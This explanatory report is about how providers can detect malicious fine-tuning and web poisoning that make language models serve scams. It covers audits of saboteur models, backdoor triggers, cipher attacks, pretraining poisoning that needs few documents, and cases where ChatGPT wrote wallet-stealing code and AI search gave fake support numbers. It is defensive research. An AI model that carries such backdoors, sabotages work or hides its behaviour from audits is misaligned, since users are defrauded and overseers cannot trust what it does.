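How a model had learned its behavior also made a large difference. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80% of the behaviors in models trained on documents that described them. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A scam group would most likely train on conversations, so its model would probably resemble the harder cases. AuditBench has no benign models, so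 it doesn't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent customer.

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it and two benign (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to judge all five, and he identified each one correctly.

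The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they barely changed the averages. For instance, if 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for harmfulness and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

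A model that asks for a false fee only when a customer complains will behave well in nearly every test conversation, so a provider should look at the model's worst answers as well as the average.

### Making a small change easier to see

The furniture shop's file, for example, includes eight dialogues that ask for a fee to be paid into the wrong account. The provider could send ordinary complaints to both models and list every fee, link and account number that only the tuned model gives.

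The provider needs to send enough test prompts to catch rare behavior. Suppose the tuned model asks for a fraudulent fee in 2% of its answers to complaints about late delivery. Twenty such complaints would have a 33% chance of producing the request at least once, and 100 would have an 87% chance. A tester who does not think to ask about late deliveries might never see it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to detect malicious fine-tuning before the model writes anything suspicious. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the original and tuned models assign to every possible next token. If fine-tuning has made words about payment more likely, the comparison can show it even when the model rarely writes them. According to the paper, these shifts can appear even in text unrelated to the behavior, so a provider may not have to guess the prompt that triggers it. Legitimate fine-tuning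 also changes many probabilities, so someone still has to decide which changes are suspicious.

A provider can also look for hidden behaviors by fine-tuning the suspect model a little more. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that this makes them more noticeable. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they were built on. It also distinguished models with a hidden behavior from otherwise identical ones without it, which is important for avoiding false alarms.

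In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviors, then trained a single add-on (a small set of extra weights) that made each version report its behavior when asked. They could then attach the add-on to a new fine-tuned model and ask about its behavior.

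The most relevant test used nine models that answered harmful requests only when they were in code. Another program condensed the add-on's reports into five guesses for each model, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts. The method caught seven of the nine models at least once. On AuditBench, an agent with the add-on succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be small.

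Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the add-on has a high false positive rate, because it often makes models report behaviors they do not have. This is a serious weakness for a provider whose customers are mostly honest. The provider can use the reports to choose what to test next, but should not use them to decide whether a customer gets the model. Creating the add-on also takes a lot of resources, although using it afterwards on many tuned models takes few.

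Another method describes what a file would teach, using only the file and the original model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to give the answers in the file:

$$\min_{s}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

Here $x_i$ is a request in the file, $y_i$ is the answer to it, $n$ is the number of examples and $s$ is the system prompt. Fine-tuning reduces the same loss, but the program changes the prompt instead of the weights.

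The program first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of a written prompt. It then asks the model to describe in words what these numbers mean. The first description is often vague, so the program builds the description one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the file.

To test this, Hu and colleagues told a Qwen model to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The files contained only numbers, yet 18 of the 20 descriptions that the program recovered named the right animal. Seven other prompt-search methods never named it. The theory behind the method assumes that a model wrote the answers while following a hidden instruction. Conversations written by human scammers do not fit that assumption, but conversations that a scam group generated with a chatbot might.

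All of these methods use the text a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to words. A provider can also examine the internal activity that produces these outputs.

### Benign jobs that weaken a model

In some of the false positives in Egler and colleagues' study, fine-tuning had made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the customer was not malicious. The model tuned on protein data answered some dangerous biology questions that the original refused, provided they looked like its training task. The model tuned on Kashmiri tried to answer harmful requests in that language, although its answers were mostly gibberish. In the published reports, the agent gave the protein model a score of 6 and the Kashmiri model a 4. It also gave a 6 to the malicious model trained on number sequences, so the score alone was not enough to distinguish the protein model's customer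 from a malicious one.

Egler and colleagues counted any alert about the benign models as an error, because nobody had meant to cause harm. That is the right way to measure whether the agent detects attackers. But a provider deciding whether to release a model also needs to know if it is dangerous, and some of those alerts would be correct for that purpose.

The provider should decide whether the customer may use the tuned model by comparing its behavior with the original's. It should decide separately what happens to the customer's account, based on evidence of the customer's intentions. A shop that accidentally weakened a model's refusals should not receive that version, but the provider should explain why and help it retrain the model.

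Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is important because a capable agent can get a harmful answer out of almost any model if it tries long enough. In one audit, the agent sent a disguised request for ways to destroy property. The original model detected the disguise and refused, but the version tuned on general instructions listed vandalism, arson and a few other methods too obvious to be of much use to a criminal.

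Small differences on a benchmark may also be due to chance. That same model gave harmful answers 7.33% of the time, compared with 5.33% for the original, but a two-point gap often occurs by chance in a test with about 300 requests. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for checking tuned models, recommends using several safety benchmarks because a single one is an unreliable summary. The library also includes methods for restoring safety after fine-tuning, so a provider can sometimes repair a weakened model instead of rejecting it.

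### What to do with an alert

A provider can put every flagged model on hold automatically, because a short delay does little harm to honest customers. A person should then read the most suspicious conversations and resend the same requests to both models. The researcher in the sabotage study needed at most two hours for five models. At that pace, reviewing 111 alerts would take about 44 hours, which is manageable for a provider with 10,000 jobs. Checking whether a business is real and owns a bank account would take longer.

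The reviewer's findings could lead to different decisions:

| What the reviewer finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The harmful answers do not recur, or the original model gives them too | Release the model and record a false alarm |
| The file looks ordinary but the model refuses less than before | Withhold this version and offer to retrain it with safety examples |
| Harmful answers depend on a condition in the training file | Refuse release and examine the customer's other jobs and accounts |
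| The model gives out payment details that do not match the business | Keep the hold until the customer explains them |
| The customer needs harmful examples for a legitimate purpose, such as detecting scams | Confirm the purpose and limit the model to that use |

When a provider refuses a file, the customer needs enough information to correct a mistake. Microsoft's message rejecting Ayala's file named the category and pointed to line numbers in the file, while the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* received only a general statement about OpenAI's policies. Line numbers help an honest customer much more than a general statement does, but they also help a dishonest one revise the file. A provider could name the category at once and discuss specific examples during an appeal, after the customer has proved who they are.

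A different employee should handle the appeal and order a new audit, because a single audit can give an unusual score. The provider's staff also need permission to read the customer's material, which Thinking Machines Lab's terms allow.

A provider that recorded these decisions could estimate its false positive rate much better than it can from five benign models. Missed cases are harder to measure. In the example, nearly 9,900 jobs passed and about nine of those were malicious, so a reviewer who checked 100 passed jobs at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. The provider can learn more by secretly submitting malicious jobs, including some built for scams, and counting how many its staff and agents catch.

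In the furniture shop's case, the reviewer would hold the model and ask the owner about the account. If the owner finds that a former employee was diverting payments, the shop can remove the eight dialogues and retrain. The provider should then send the new model the same complaints about late deliveries to check that it no longer asks for the fee.

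## Looking inside a fine-tuned model for signs of harmful training

Training on a few bad examples changes a model's weights and the numbers it calculates while producing each answer, even if the tuned model answers every test question normally. A provider that has both the original and the tuned model can compare these numbers, and may find a trace of the bad examples before the model produces any harmful text.

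### Hidden states and how fine-tuning moves them

A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it inside a model. Models often have a few dozen layers, and each layer recalculates the hidden state.

To see what fine-tuning changed, a defender gives the same texts to both models and averages the difference between their hidden states:

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_{\text{original}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

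Here $x_i$ is one of the texts, $n$ is the number of texts, and $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, every number in the average would be zero.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried this on 33 models of 1 billion to 32 billion weights that researchers had tuned for narrow purposes. They looked only at the first five tokens of each of 10,000 passages, which came from the kind of data used in pretraining and were unrelated to the fine-tuning.

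They turned the average difference into words in two ways. They looked up the tokens most closely linked to it, and they added it to the tuned model's hidden states while the model was writing, which exaggerated what the training had taught. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the linked tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added the difference, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

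An AI agent that had this material and could ask both models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent that could only ask questions did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

These traces show what the training was about, but not whether the customer was honest. Traces in a model tuned by a reputable investment adviser would probably point to stocks too. The traces also faded when the training data included unrelated text. Minder and colleagues think the model overlearns whatever all its examples have in common. For the furniture shop's file, the average difference would therefore probably point to furniture and not to the eight requests for a false fee.

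A defender can look for individual prompts that a suspect model processes unusually, instead of averaging over all prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the suspect model with a reference model whose hidden states match the suspect's on ordinary text, then ranks prompts by how much the two models differ. Both a backdoor's trigger and prompts similar in meaning stood out, so a defender did not have to guess the trigger's exact words. The signal was strong for backdoors but only modest for models that censor certain topics.

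### CANARY

Fine-tuning changes a model's tone and formatting as well as its behavior, and these harmless changes can hide the important ones. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to remove them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a subject or a style of writing. The check works as follows:

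1. Train the sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the original model.
2. Give 10 to 30 unlabeled prompts to both models. For each prompt, subtract the original model's hidden state at the last token from the tuned model's, at a layer near the middle.
3. Rewrite the difference as features and set the style features to zero. Parekh identifies these by exaggerating the difference between the models and seeing which features weaken most. They mainly track formatting, punctuation and formality.
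4. Turn the remaining features back into a list of numbers, and add up the squares of those numbers to get a score.
5. Average the scores over the prompts and compare the result with that of a tuned model known to be clean.

Parekh reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a random contaminated case scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The main test fine-tuned a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion weights on examples of medical advice, of which 1%, 2%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% were harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every level. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave about 0.5, so the check did not react to every kind of fine-tuning.

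The check caught every contaminated case at the 1% level with an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the clean average. Parekh puts the false positive rate below 2.5%, but this figure follows from the choice of threshold, not from a count of false alarms.

Two results give reason to doubt that detection is perfect. At 1% contamination, the average score was 3.28 standard deviations above the clean average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 90% would pass the threshold, so the perfect result may come from a small sample. The gap was only slightly larger at 20% contamination (3.67 standard deviations), which is odd for a score meant to reflect harmful training.

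Parekh reports in the abstract that CANARY perfectly detects 1% contamination in four models, but the results are at 1% for only one model and at 5% or 10% for the other three. The AUROC for SmolLM2-1.7B, one of those three, was only about 0.82, because clean versions of that model varied widely in their scores. The AUROC was also lower, at 0.82 to 0.86, when the Qwen model was tuned through a small adapter (a set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model). Adapters are an inexpensive and common way to fine-tune, so many honest customers use them too.

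Parekh also says that no check of a model's answers can detect contamination below 7.5%, but the evidence is one method tried on 30 prompts. After reading the training file, an auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues got many harmful answers from a model whose training data contained 1% malicious examples. Examining hidden states is therefore more likely to help a provider that does not know what to ask the model.

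Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities is simpler, because it needs no autoencoder, and may work as well as CANARY. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.96 at picking out individual harmful prompts. However, a provider can also switch off some of the autoencoder's features, which cut harmful answers from 70% to 10% in the Qwen model.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that turns one hidden state into a probability:

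$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. To calculate $w\cdot h$, the program multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $w$ and adds the results. It learns $w$ and $b$ from requests that people have labeled as harmful or harmless.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and training gave $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A request for a phishing email has the hidden state (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), so $w\cdot h+b$ is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3, and the probe gives a probability of 0.79 that the request is harmful. A question about delivery times has the hidden state (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), which gives −1.0 and a probability of 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the phishing request.

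Fine-tuning then moves the phishing request's hidden state to (0.6, 0.7, 0.6). The sum falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the probe misses the request. The request still scores higher than the delivery question, and a threshold of 0.4 would separate them again.

Cao and colleagues found this pattern in models whose refusals had weakened. At the last token before the answer, probes from the original model missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, though they still ranked nearly all of them above harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the same kind of probe missed at most 3%. A provider that reuses a probe on tuned models should therefore apply it at the request's last token, or set a new threshold for each model.

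The loss of separation just before the answer can serve as a warning because it appears early in training. After 25 of 200 training steps, models that would end up with weakened refusals had typically lost half their separation, while their compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 percentage points, out of an eventual 22. A provider could monitor the separation during training and stop the job if it drops. However, all of these models were trained on harmless data, so such a warning is not evidence of bad intent.

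*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested a probe for detecting when customers have taught a model to exchange harmful requests and answers in cipher. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on harmless and malicious datasets. They trained one probe on hidden states from several of these copies, then tested it on new requests, including some in ciphers absent from its training data. The table shows the range of accuracy across the test sets.

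| Check | Uncoded requests to benign models | Coded harmful requests, familiar codes | Coded harmful requests, new codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.6–100% | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |
| A Claude model told to look for coded text | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| The tuned model judging requests itself | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0% | 0–0.2% |

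The probe was the most consistent of the four and takes very little compute to run. But every coded request in the test was harmful, so a probe that had only learned to recognize coded text would have scored just as well. Such a probe would also flag harmless coded messages. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes and improved sharply once its training included one family of codes. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize harm in any code, but the improvement fits equally well with it having only learned to recognize coded text.

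This probe checks requests while customers are using a tuned model. Before release, a provider could also run a set of test requests through the probe to decide whether to release the model. The study does not report separate results for fraud, and the researchers did not test the probe against attackers who know about it.

### Comparing the weights

A provider can also subtract the original model's weights from the tuned model's, without running either model on any text. The difference is hard to interpret because every fine-tuning job changes the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked all the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes affected them. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so they were mostly unrelated to either customer's data.

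Khilar fine-tuned a handful of clean models from the same original and looked for tokens that stood out only in the suspect model. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the secret trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The check fails against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the training to defeat it.

Signs of poisoning may be faint even with a clean model for comparison. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that poisoned models moved further from the original than clean ones trained in the same way. In *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), however, the weight changes from poisoned and clean training were nearly identical.

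Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor a model in use by drawing on the difference between its weights before and after fine-tuning. They calculate the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output, then record how closely hidden states align with these directions during ordinary conversations. The method flags later conversations that fall outside the normal range. Across nine groups of backdoored models, it flagged at least 93% of conversations containing the trigger in eight groups and 67% in the other. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

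A provider needs many ordinary conversations to set these ranges. If it monitors $t$ directions and has seen about $n$ conversations, the false positive rate is at most roughly $2t/n$. With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, $t$ is 1,280, so the provider needs 256,000 conversations to guarantee a rate of roughly 1% or less. The check suits rare secret triggers better than scams. Complaints about late deliveries would fall within the normal range, so the check might never flag a model that answers them by demanding a false fee.

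Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a backdoor closer to payment fraud. It made a small Gemma model write code that contacted the wrong web server, much as a fraudulent invoice names the wrong bank account. A program made a one-page list of the tokens that the weight changes affected most. A language model read this list and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to change, then flagged anything suspicious that the brief did not cover.

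It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the brief said that the new server was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47, so it would rarely flag the model of an honest customer who explains a change. It did much worse when the change to the address was subtle.

Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut gave the same reviewer a list of the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely on six example tasks, and the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models. The difference was far greater for adapters, where the reviewer flagged 41 of 48 from the token lists and none from the weights.

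Other researchers have had more success with adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described each adapter with 20 numbers, such as how large its weight changes were and how concentrated they were in a few directions. They trained a classifier on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. For each model, it correctly classified all 50 new benign adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. Zero false alarms among 50 benign adapters is still consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

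Studies disagree about which of these measurements is most useful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the changes was among the weakest signals and that concentration was much more useful. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found almost the reverse. One measure of size perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones, while concentration performed near chance, though the study had only four clean adapters. A classifier built for one model and training method may therefore fail on another. Detection can also be less accurate on larger models. Khilar cites earlier work in which the AUROC of detection from weights fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for those with 7 billion.

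### Scoring the training data

The original model's hidden states can also help a provider judge a customer's file before training. The provider first finds a direction for an unwanted trait, for example by comparing hidden states when a model is being malicious and when it is not. It then scores each training example by how far the example would push the model that way. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare several scores, including this one, called the projection difference:

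$$s = v\cdot\bigl(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the trait direction, $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer in the customer's file, and $y'$ is the answer the original model would give. If the two answers show the trait equally, the score is near zero and the model has little to learn from the example. A high score means the customer's answer shows more of the trait than the original model's.

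Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, mostly because the original model has to write an answer to every request in the file. Leaving out these answers ($y'$) cut the time to 57 seconds. Computing full influence scores, which estimate how each example would change the weights, took about 1,160 seconds.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on files that were half benign and half bad, including bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less malicious in every case. The fast scores worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, but were unreliable for material such as incorrect mathematics, which doesn't look malicious. A polite request for a false fee could be hard to score for the same reason.

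They also tried the scores on a real collection of conversations, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training a Qwen model on the whole collection raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its maliciousness from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the fastest method ranked safest gave the same test score and a maliciousness of 0.8.

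Removing the worst examples does not make a thoroughly bad file safe. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tuned a model on bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the 20% most influential examples lowered this only to 40%. Removing the 20% least influential raised it to nearly 55%, so the influence scores were informative. They worked best on the model that had produced them and only partly carried over to others, so a provider would have to recalculate them whenever it changed its base model.

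An AI system can also estimate the effect of a training file just by reading it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rate how strongly a dataset encouraged bad behavior. They combined this rating with how common each kind of behavior was and how often the model showed it before tuning. The forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.80 on new models and datasets, compared with 0.65 for the best result from asking a leading model directly. The method needs no access to hidden states, but it is much too inaccurate to use for rejecting customers automatically.

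### Using these checks against scams

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on scam conversations. The table shows what each kind of check requires and how closely its test cases resembled fraud.

| Check | What the defender needs | Largest model tested | Closest test to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden-state difference | Both models and ordinary text | 32 billion weights | Risky financial advice |
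| CANARY | Both models, a few prompts, a sparse autoencoder and a clean tuned model | 2 billion | Harmful medical advice |
| Linear probe | The tuned model's hidden states and labeled requests | 70 billion | General harmful requests |
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights, and often clean or poisoned tuned models | About 8 billion | Code that contacts the wrong server |
| Projection difference | The training file, the original model and a trait direction | 8 billion | Harmful medical advice |

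A provider could fill this gap by fine-tuning some copies of its own model on scam dialogues and others on dialogues from honest sales, debt collection and customer service, then comparing the two groups. Without that comparison, it could mistake signs of ordinary business for signs of fraud.

These methods would still miss some fraud. In the furniture shop's case, a probe applied only to the customer's request would miss it, as a filter on requests would. The projection difference is more likely to catch it, because the original model would not ask a customer with a late sofa for an extra fee. But if the shop really does charge a delivery fee, the eight dialogues might differ from the honest ones only in the account number. The model has no information about whose account that is, so its hidden states cannot reveal the fraud.

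## Finding scam links and phone numbers planted on the web

A scammer can get a fraudulent link or phone number into a model's answers just by publishing it on the web, without an account with the model's provider. Scammers could also tamper with user ratings or shared datasets. A planted page may reach users through the model's training data or through retrieval. Deleting the page only stops retrieval, so the provider has to find out where a bad answer came from.

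### A stolen wallet key

The cryptocurrency trader who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 began by asking ChatGPT for a program to buy a token. ChatGPT first wrote a program for the wrong blockchain, then a general one for the right blockchain, Solana. Neither sent anything to scammers. The trader then said the program had to buy through Pump.fun, a popular trading platform. According to Chen and colleagues, who studied the trader's published chat history, Pump.fun had no official programming interface for this. ChatGPT's next version sent the order to a web address run by scammers, along with the private key to the trader's wallet.

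Anyone who has a private key controls everything in the wallet. Legitimate trading services never ask for it, because the user's own computer signs each order with the key and sends only the signature. An experienced programmer would probably have noticed the problem. The trader had several chances to notice it, because he went back to ChatGPT repeatedly to fix errors in the program. The thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes of his running the finished version. Heise online's news report *ChatGPT* adds that he had used his main wallet rather than a separate one for testing.

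In CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the founder of the security firm SlowMist warned of harmful code in training data. ChatGPT may have learned this address from such code, but Chen and colleagues put the training cutoff of GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of the time, at October 2023, more than a year before the theft. They do not establish which model the trader used or when the scammers' pages first appeared. ChatGPT could also search the web by the time of the theft, so it may have looked up the address instead.

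GitHub quickly removed the scammers' code after the trader reported it. Their service was still running in August 2025, at a slightly different address.

### Turning scam sites into test requests

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to find out whether the theft was a rare accident. It works as follows:

1. Take two public blocklists of scam sites, with 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and keep the pages that are still online and readable. This left 28,570 pages.
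2. Extract the visible text of each page.
3. Have a language model read the text and write programming requests that the page might help to answer. Three models wrote 265,114 requests in total.
4. Give the requests to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.
5. Extract every link from the programs they write and look it up in three services that track malicious sites. A program counts as malicious if any of the services flags a link in it.

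On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious link. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. In total, about 44,000 of 1.06 million programs had such a link. When Chen and colleagues changed a setting to make the answers more varied, the rates stayed between 4.19% and 5.09% in the combinations they repeated.

Ordinary programmers should expect a rate lower than 4.24%, because every request came from a scam page and the instructions asked for requests likely to lead a model to that page. In their ICML 2026 conference slides, Chen and colleagues say the 4.24% applies to sensitive topics that scammers often exploit.

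### Links that a model may have guessed

A malicious link in an answer does not prove that the model learned it in training, because the model could have guessed the address from a name in the request. One test request was for a program to use a Bitcoin service whose name ended in ".io", like a web address. All four models wrote code that contacted an address made from that name. The address was on a blocklist but was not the address of the page that had inspired the request. Grok Code Fast 1, which Chen and colleagues tested later, added a comment that the address was assumed and that the user should verify it.

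Chen and colleagues found 2,029 malicious domains (the main part of a web address) that appeared in the answers of all four models. They take this as a sign that companies collect much of the same scam material from the public web. That is plausible, but models given the same brand name could also generate the same domain even if it wasn't in their training data.

Repeating the test with invented brand names would help show whether models learned the scam addresses from their training data or guessed them. If models gave confident addresses for companies that do not exist, much of the 4.24% could be guesswork. Filtering the training data would not prevent those guesses, but checking the finished answer would catch any that led to a known scam site. The wallet theft is harder to explain as a guess, because ChatGPT's code worked with a real scam service.

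### Why 12.9% to 47.3% is not an everyday rate

Chen and colleagues also made a harder test for newer models. They started with the 3,150 requests that had led all four original models to write a malicious link. They kept all 1,159 that did not mention a known scam address and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Three reviewers then removed 182 that were not ordinary coding tasks, which left 1,377. About half concern cryptocurrency, and the rest cover subjects such as online shopping, finance and travel.

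The table shows how seven models released in 2025 did on this test.

| Model | Malicious programs, share of all requests | Malicious programs, share of completed answers | Requests blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
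| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

These percentages are high partly because the researchers chose requests that the four original models had all failed. Those models therefore scored 100% on the 1,377 requests by design, although they averaged only 4.24% on the full set. The 47.3% score is what Chen and colleagues call a stress-test rate, and it does not mean that nearly half of a model's everyday programs contain scam links.

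GPT-4o's score fell to 50.04% when the researchers retested it about two months later. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some of the drop may come from how the requests were selected, because a model that failed on a request once will not necessarily fail on it again. The four weakest of the newer models did only slightly better than GPT-4o did on the retest.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it blocked many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

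All seven models are more than a year old. A provider could measure how often its current models produce scam links in everyday use by running the same link check on a random sample of the programs they write for users.

### Contamination or poisoning

Scam2Prompt provides little evidence of deliberate poisoning. Chen and colleagues started with sites that scammers had built to cheat people, and found that models give out scam addresses. Accidental contamination of the training data could produce the same result. The researchers did not plant anything themselves or examine any model's training data.

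The wallet theft most strongly suggests that scammers intended to poison language models. Their documentation described buying tokens on Pump.fun through Solana in nearly the same words that the trader used. But the wording, like the choice of sites, does not prove that intent, because programmers also type those words into search engines.

A provider has the training data, so it can also search for a scam address, list the pages that contain it, and compare their dates and wording. Dozens of nearly identical pages that appeared on unrelated sites in the same week would point to an organized campaign. The provider would still not know whether the campaign was aimed at models or at people, but it would know which other pages to remove from the data.

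### How few documents a poisoner needs

Deliberate poisoning can take very little text, at least for simple behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100.

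Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in this experiment. The 250 documents contained only about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. One made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. The other fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

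Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives safety training. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading commercial models.

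More recent work shows that a more complex backdoor, which makes a model issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears, can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to teach the models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and run commands on a computer.

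The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once, so the chance of success in a single attempt is lower than the rates given here. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), 51.9% for the middle one (1.7 billion) and 92.7% for the largest (4 billion). With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

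Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ability tests. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but the 92.7% result took 200 times as much poison. These findings count against the view in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that later training removes much of the effect of early poison.

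Neither team planted a false phone number, and the figure of 250 documents may not apply to that case. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that had no other meaning for the model to learn, whereas a large airline's real number may appear on thousands of legitimate pages. A scammer probably has a better chance when no correct answer exists online, as when the trader asked for an interface that Pump.fun did not provide.

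### Fake support numbers in AI answers

Scammers can reach users much faster if a system looks up web pages while answering. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who needed a shuttle to a cruise ship, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number. He called the number in the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above some search results.

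The man who answered knew what the company's shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked up passengers. He offered to waive the shuttle fees, and Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. Rivlin noticed two false charges the next day, canceled the card and got the charges reversed. The Post's reporter found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the same phone number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess.

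Google told the Post that AI Overviews direct people to the correct number for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the false numbers and was working on rarer searches. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had used were no longer online, but that the chatbot's answers could take time to reflect this.

Google reasonably distinguishes between common and rare searches, but people have few other sources for rare searches. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, called a support number from an AI Overview. The person who answered asked the caller to share their screen and accept a request for money. The service offers support only by chat, so any phone number would have been false.

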